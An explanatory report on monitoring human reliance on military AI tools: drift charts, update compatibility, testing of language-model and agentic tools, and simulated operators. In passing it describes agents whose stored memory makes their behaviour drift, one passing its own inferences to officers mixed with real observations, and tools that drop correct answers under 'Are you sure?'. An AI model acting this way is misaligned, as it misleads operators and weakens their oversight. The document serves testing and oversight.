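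Weekly figures jump about, and a slow change is easy to miss among them. A cumulative-sum chart makes it visible by adding up small departures from normal:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

Here x is the percentage of advice that crews accepted unchecked this week, and S starts at 0. Suppose x was about 20% in the operational test and the squadron wants to know if it reaches 30%. The value of k is commonly set halfway between the two, at 25. The squadron investigates when S goes above a limit, in this case 30.

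| Week | x | Previous S + x − 25 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0 + 22 − 25 = −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | 0 + 28 − 25 = 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 31 | 3 + 31 − 25 = 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 33 | 9 + 33 − 25 = 17 | 17 |
| 5 | 35 | 17 + 35 − 25 = 27 | 27 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 + 36 − 25 = 38 | 38 |

The chart raises an alarm in week six, although no single week stands out. Because S can't fall below zero, a long period of careful checking can't push it so low that a later alarm is delayed.

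A lower limit would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, especially when there is little advice to count. If the true figure stays at 20% and crews receive ten independent pieces of advice a week, this chart will raise a false alarm about once every 40 weeks. With 50 pieces a week, it will almost never do so. The squadron should also keep k fixed. If it recalculated "normal" from each month's data, a gradual change would be counted as normal. Richard and colleagues note this risk for monitoring thresholds that update automatically.

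An alert that crews are making fewer checks is a reason to investigate, since the change may be justified. If the squadron has moved to an area where hostile contacts are more common, more of its alarms will be right, and turning without checking is more reasonable than before. Crews may also have learned which alarms need a check. Planting errors in a simulator can help show whether the change is justified. If crews catch as many errors as they did in the original test, they have probably become more efficient, but if they catch half as many, they have become careless or lost a skill.

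In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of chart on eight people who read chest X-rays at two British hospital trusts. Each reader accepted or rejected an AI tool's findings on 180 old X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI showed no trend at one trust but increased at the other, from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth according to the fitted model. No reader's own chart crossed its limits. At the second trust, one reader drifted towards accepting more findings and another towards accepting fewer, which an average would partly hide.

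The researchers had no correct answers to check the readings against, so they couldn't tell whether readers at the second trust had become complacent or had learned that the AI was usually right. These readers also did the study alongside their clinical duties, while those at the first trust had dedicated sessions. With four readers at each trust, the study is better evidence that such monitoring is feasible than of how doctors' behaviour changes over time. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

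### When an update makes the team worse

Software updates cause sudden changes as well as slow ones. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment in which online workers played a game where an AI labelled 150 objects as defective or not. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead request a perfectly accurate check, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as mislabelling blue squares.

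Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better when the update only removed errors. When it also introduced errors on objects the AI used to get right, they did worse than teams whose AI stayed at 80%, because workers had to relearn the AI's pattern of errors.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 objects. The new one is right on 70 of those 80 and on 15 of the other 20, so its accuracy is 85% and its compatibility score is 70/80, or 87.5%. A worker who had learned exactly when the old version was right earned $3.20 per 100 objects. If the worker keeps the same habits after the update, they gain $2.80 on the 70 objects and lose $1.60 on the ten new errors, and so earn $1.20.

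Workers in a game adapt within minutes and nobody gets hurt, so the experiment shows that the harm can occur but not how long it would last in a squadron. Later work suggests that operators may not notice an update. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to identify faces in historical photographs with help from one of two face-recognition models, which the researchers swapped at random. Participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous photograph and were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing.

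Their behaviour still changed. With the newer model, they spent about 17 seconds less on each search and were more willing to declare a match. They found 63% of the correct matches on the screen, compared with 56% with the older model, and the matches they declared were correct about as often with both models. Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but these percentages exclude matches that the model never displayed. In a separate benchmark, the newer model retrieved 76% of correct matches and the older one 54%. Multiplying the retrieval rates by the shares found on screen suggests a considerable gain, from roughly 30% of all correct matches with the older model to 48% with the newer one.

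Users who are told about a new version can still misunderstand it. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo-identification website could switch between the two models and knew which was new. They developed contradictory theories about how each one worked, and some thought the older model was slower although both took the same time. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. A squadron's update notice should therefore list new errors, such as "now mistakes this coastal radar for a launcher", and crews should see a few of them in the simulator before they fly.

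### Tools that write, and tools that act

Replaying old recordings works for a detector because the same signal produces the same alarm, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and staff can ask it almost anything. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) proposes tests for such tools, which the Pentagon's AI manual leaves out. Testers should vary the users, the wording, the tasks and the documents that the tool draws on. They should include questions whose right answer is "no", questions built on a false claim, and questions that the documents can't answer. They can also ask "Are you sure?" to see whether the tool abandons a correct answer.

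Testers need to ask each question many times. If planning software gives an acceptable plan nine times out of ten, three trials will all succeed 73% of the time, and testers need 29 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. O'Brien advises keeping the system fixed during each test and repeating the test as the system is updated. She also warns that users may check facts less over time, which more trials of the software alone can't reveal.

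Agentic tools pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and software along the way. In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing, but Richard and colleagues explain why that promise is hard to keep. An agent that stores information from earlier work can start to behave differently without any update. In one of their scenarios, a ship-tracking system passes its own inferences to the next watch along with real observations, and the new officer can't tell them apart.

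One proposal is to run the agent many times from the same starting memory to measure its normal variation, then monitor its steps in service for anything outside that range. A unit could also keep a frozen copy of the tested system and feed it a sample of real inputs. If the fielded planner repeatedly ranks a bridge as the first target and the frozen copy ranks it third, the fielded planner's accumulated memory is a likely cause. Other proposals include fielding in stages, renewing approval when behaviour changes, specifying when test evidence expires, and naming someone responsible for that evidence.

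Researchers have tried some of these methods on benchmarks and software tasks, but Richard and colleagues state that many exist only in preprints and lack validation in command and control. They also state that nobody has settled how much change should trigger a new test. Their review covers public documents, so classified work may be further ahead. A frozen copy also can't detect an officer who has stopped reading the agent's plans.

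### Simulated operators

Since crews are scarce and software changes often, testers may want to replace some crews with simulated ones, either programs that follow written rules or language models that act as officers. These are useful for testing the software. A simulated officer can send a planner thousands of questions overnight, with the typing errors and vague wording that O'Brien recommends including, and expose failures before real staff see them.

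Reliance is harder to measure with simulated operators, because their habits come from their makers, as in Singh and Szajnfarber's 2025 simulations, or from their training data. A programmer would probably write an operator who uses good automation more than poor automation, but the Army aviators in Ranes's 2025 study did not do this. Among the X-ray readers studied in 2026, two people with the same level of trust drifted in opposite directions, and a simulated average reader would have shown neither change.

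Testers could check a simulated crew by having it fly missions that real crews have already flown and seeing whether it picks the same routes and misses the same planted errors. A good match would apply only to the system and conditions compared. After an update or a year of experience, real crews may behave in ways that the simulated crew's data does not cover. Simulated operators can help choose which missions to test, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not justify replacing people with them in the final test of reliance.

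### Surveillance, workload and secrecy

Pilots may reasonably object that a log of every unchecked alarm is surveillance. If commanders use the log for promotions, the data will also become less reliable, because pilots will learn to produce good records, perhaps by glancing at the window so the eye tracker records it, without looking for anything. Reporting only squadron totals would protect individuals but could hide a crew that has stopped checking. A compromise is to let the outside test team see each crew's records under a code, and to bar commanders from using the records for discipline except in cases of deliberate misconduct.

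Monitoring also takes work. Storing a line of text for each alarm takes little effort, but somebody has to investigate whenever a chart crosses its limit. If 12 crews each have a chart that raises a false alarm every 40 weeks, the squadron will have to investigate one about every three weeks. Charting the squadron as a whole, and examining single crews only when its chart crosses the limit, would reduce the load but could miss crews that drift in opposite directions.

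Monitoring can fail if the data is deleted too early. The X-ray platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers collected one trust's data after that, so they lost the records they needed to study data drift and changes in the AI's output there. A squadron could delete cockpit video after a few weeks but should keep the alarm log at least until the next full test.

The log would also be useful to an enemy, since it shows where the detector fails and which alarms crews ignore. Luis and colleagues kept patients' images inside each hospital trust and shared only summary results. Squadrons could likewise keep their logs and send only weekly totals to the test team, which would visit to examine individual flights. Even totals can reveal a weakness, so the test team might have to classify them, but crews still need to know about any weakness that affects how they should fly.
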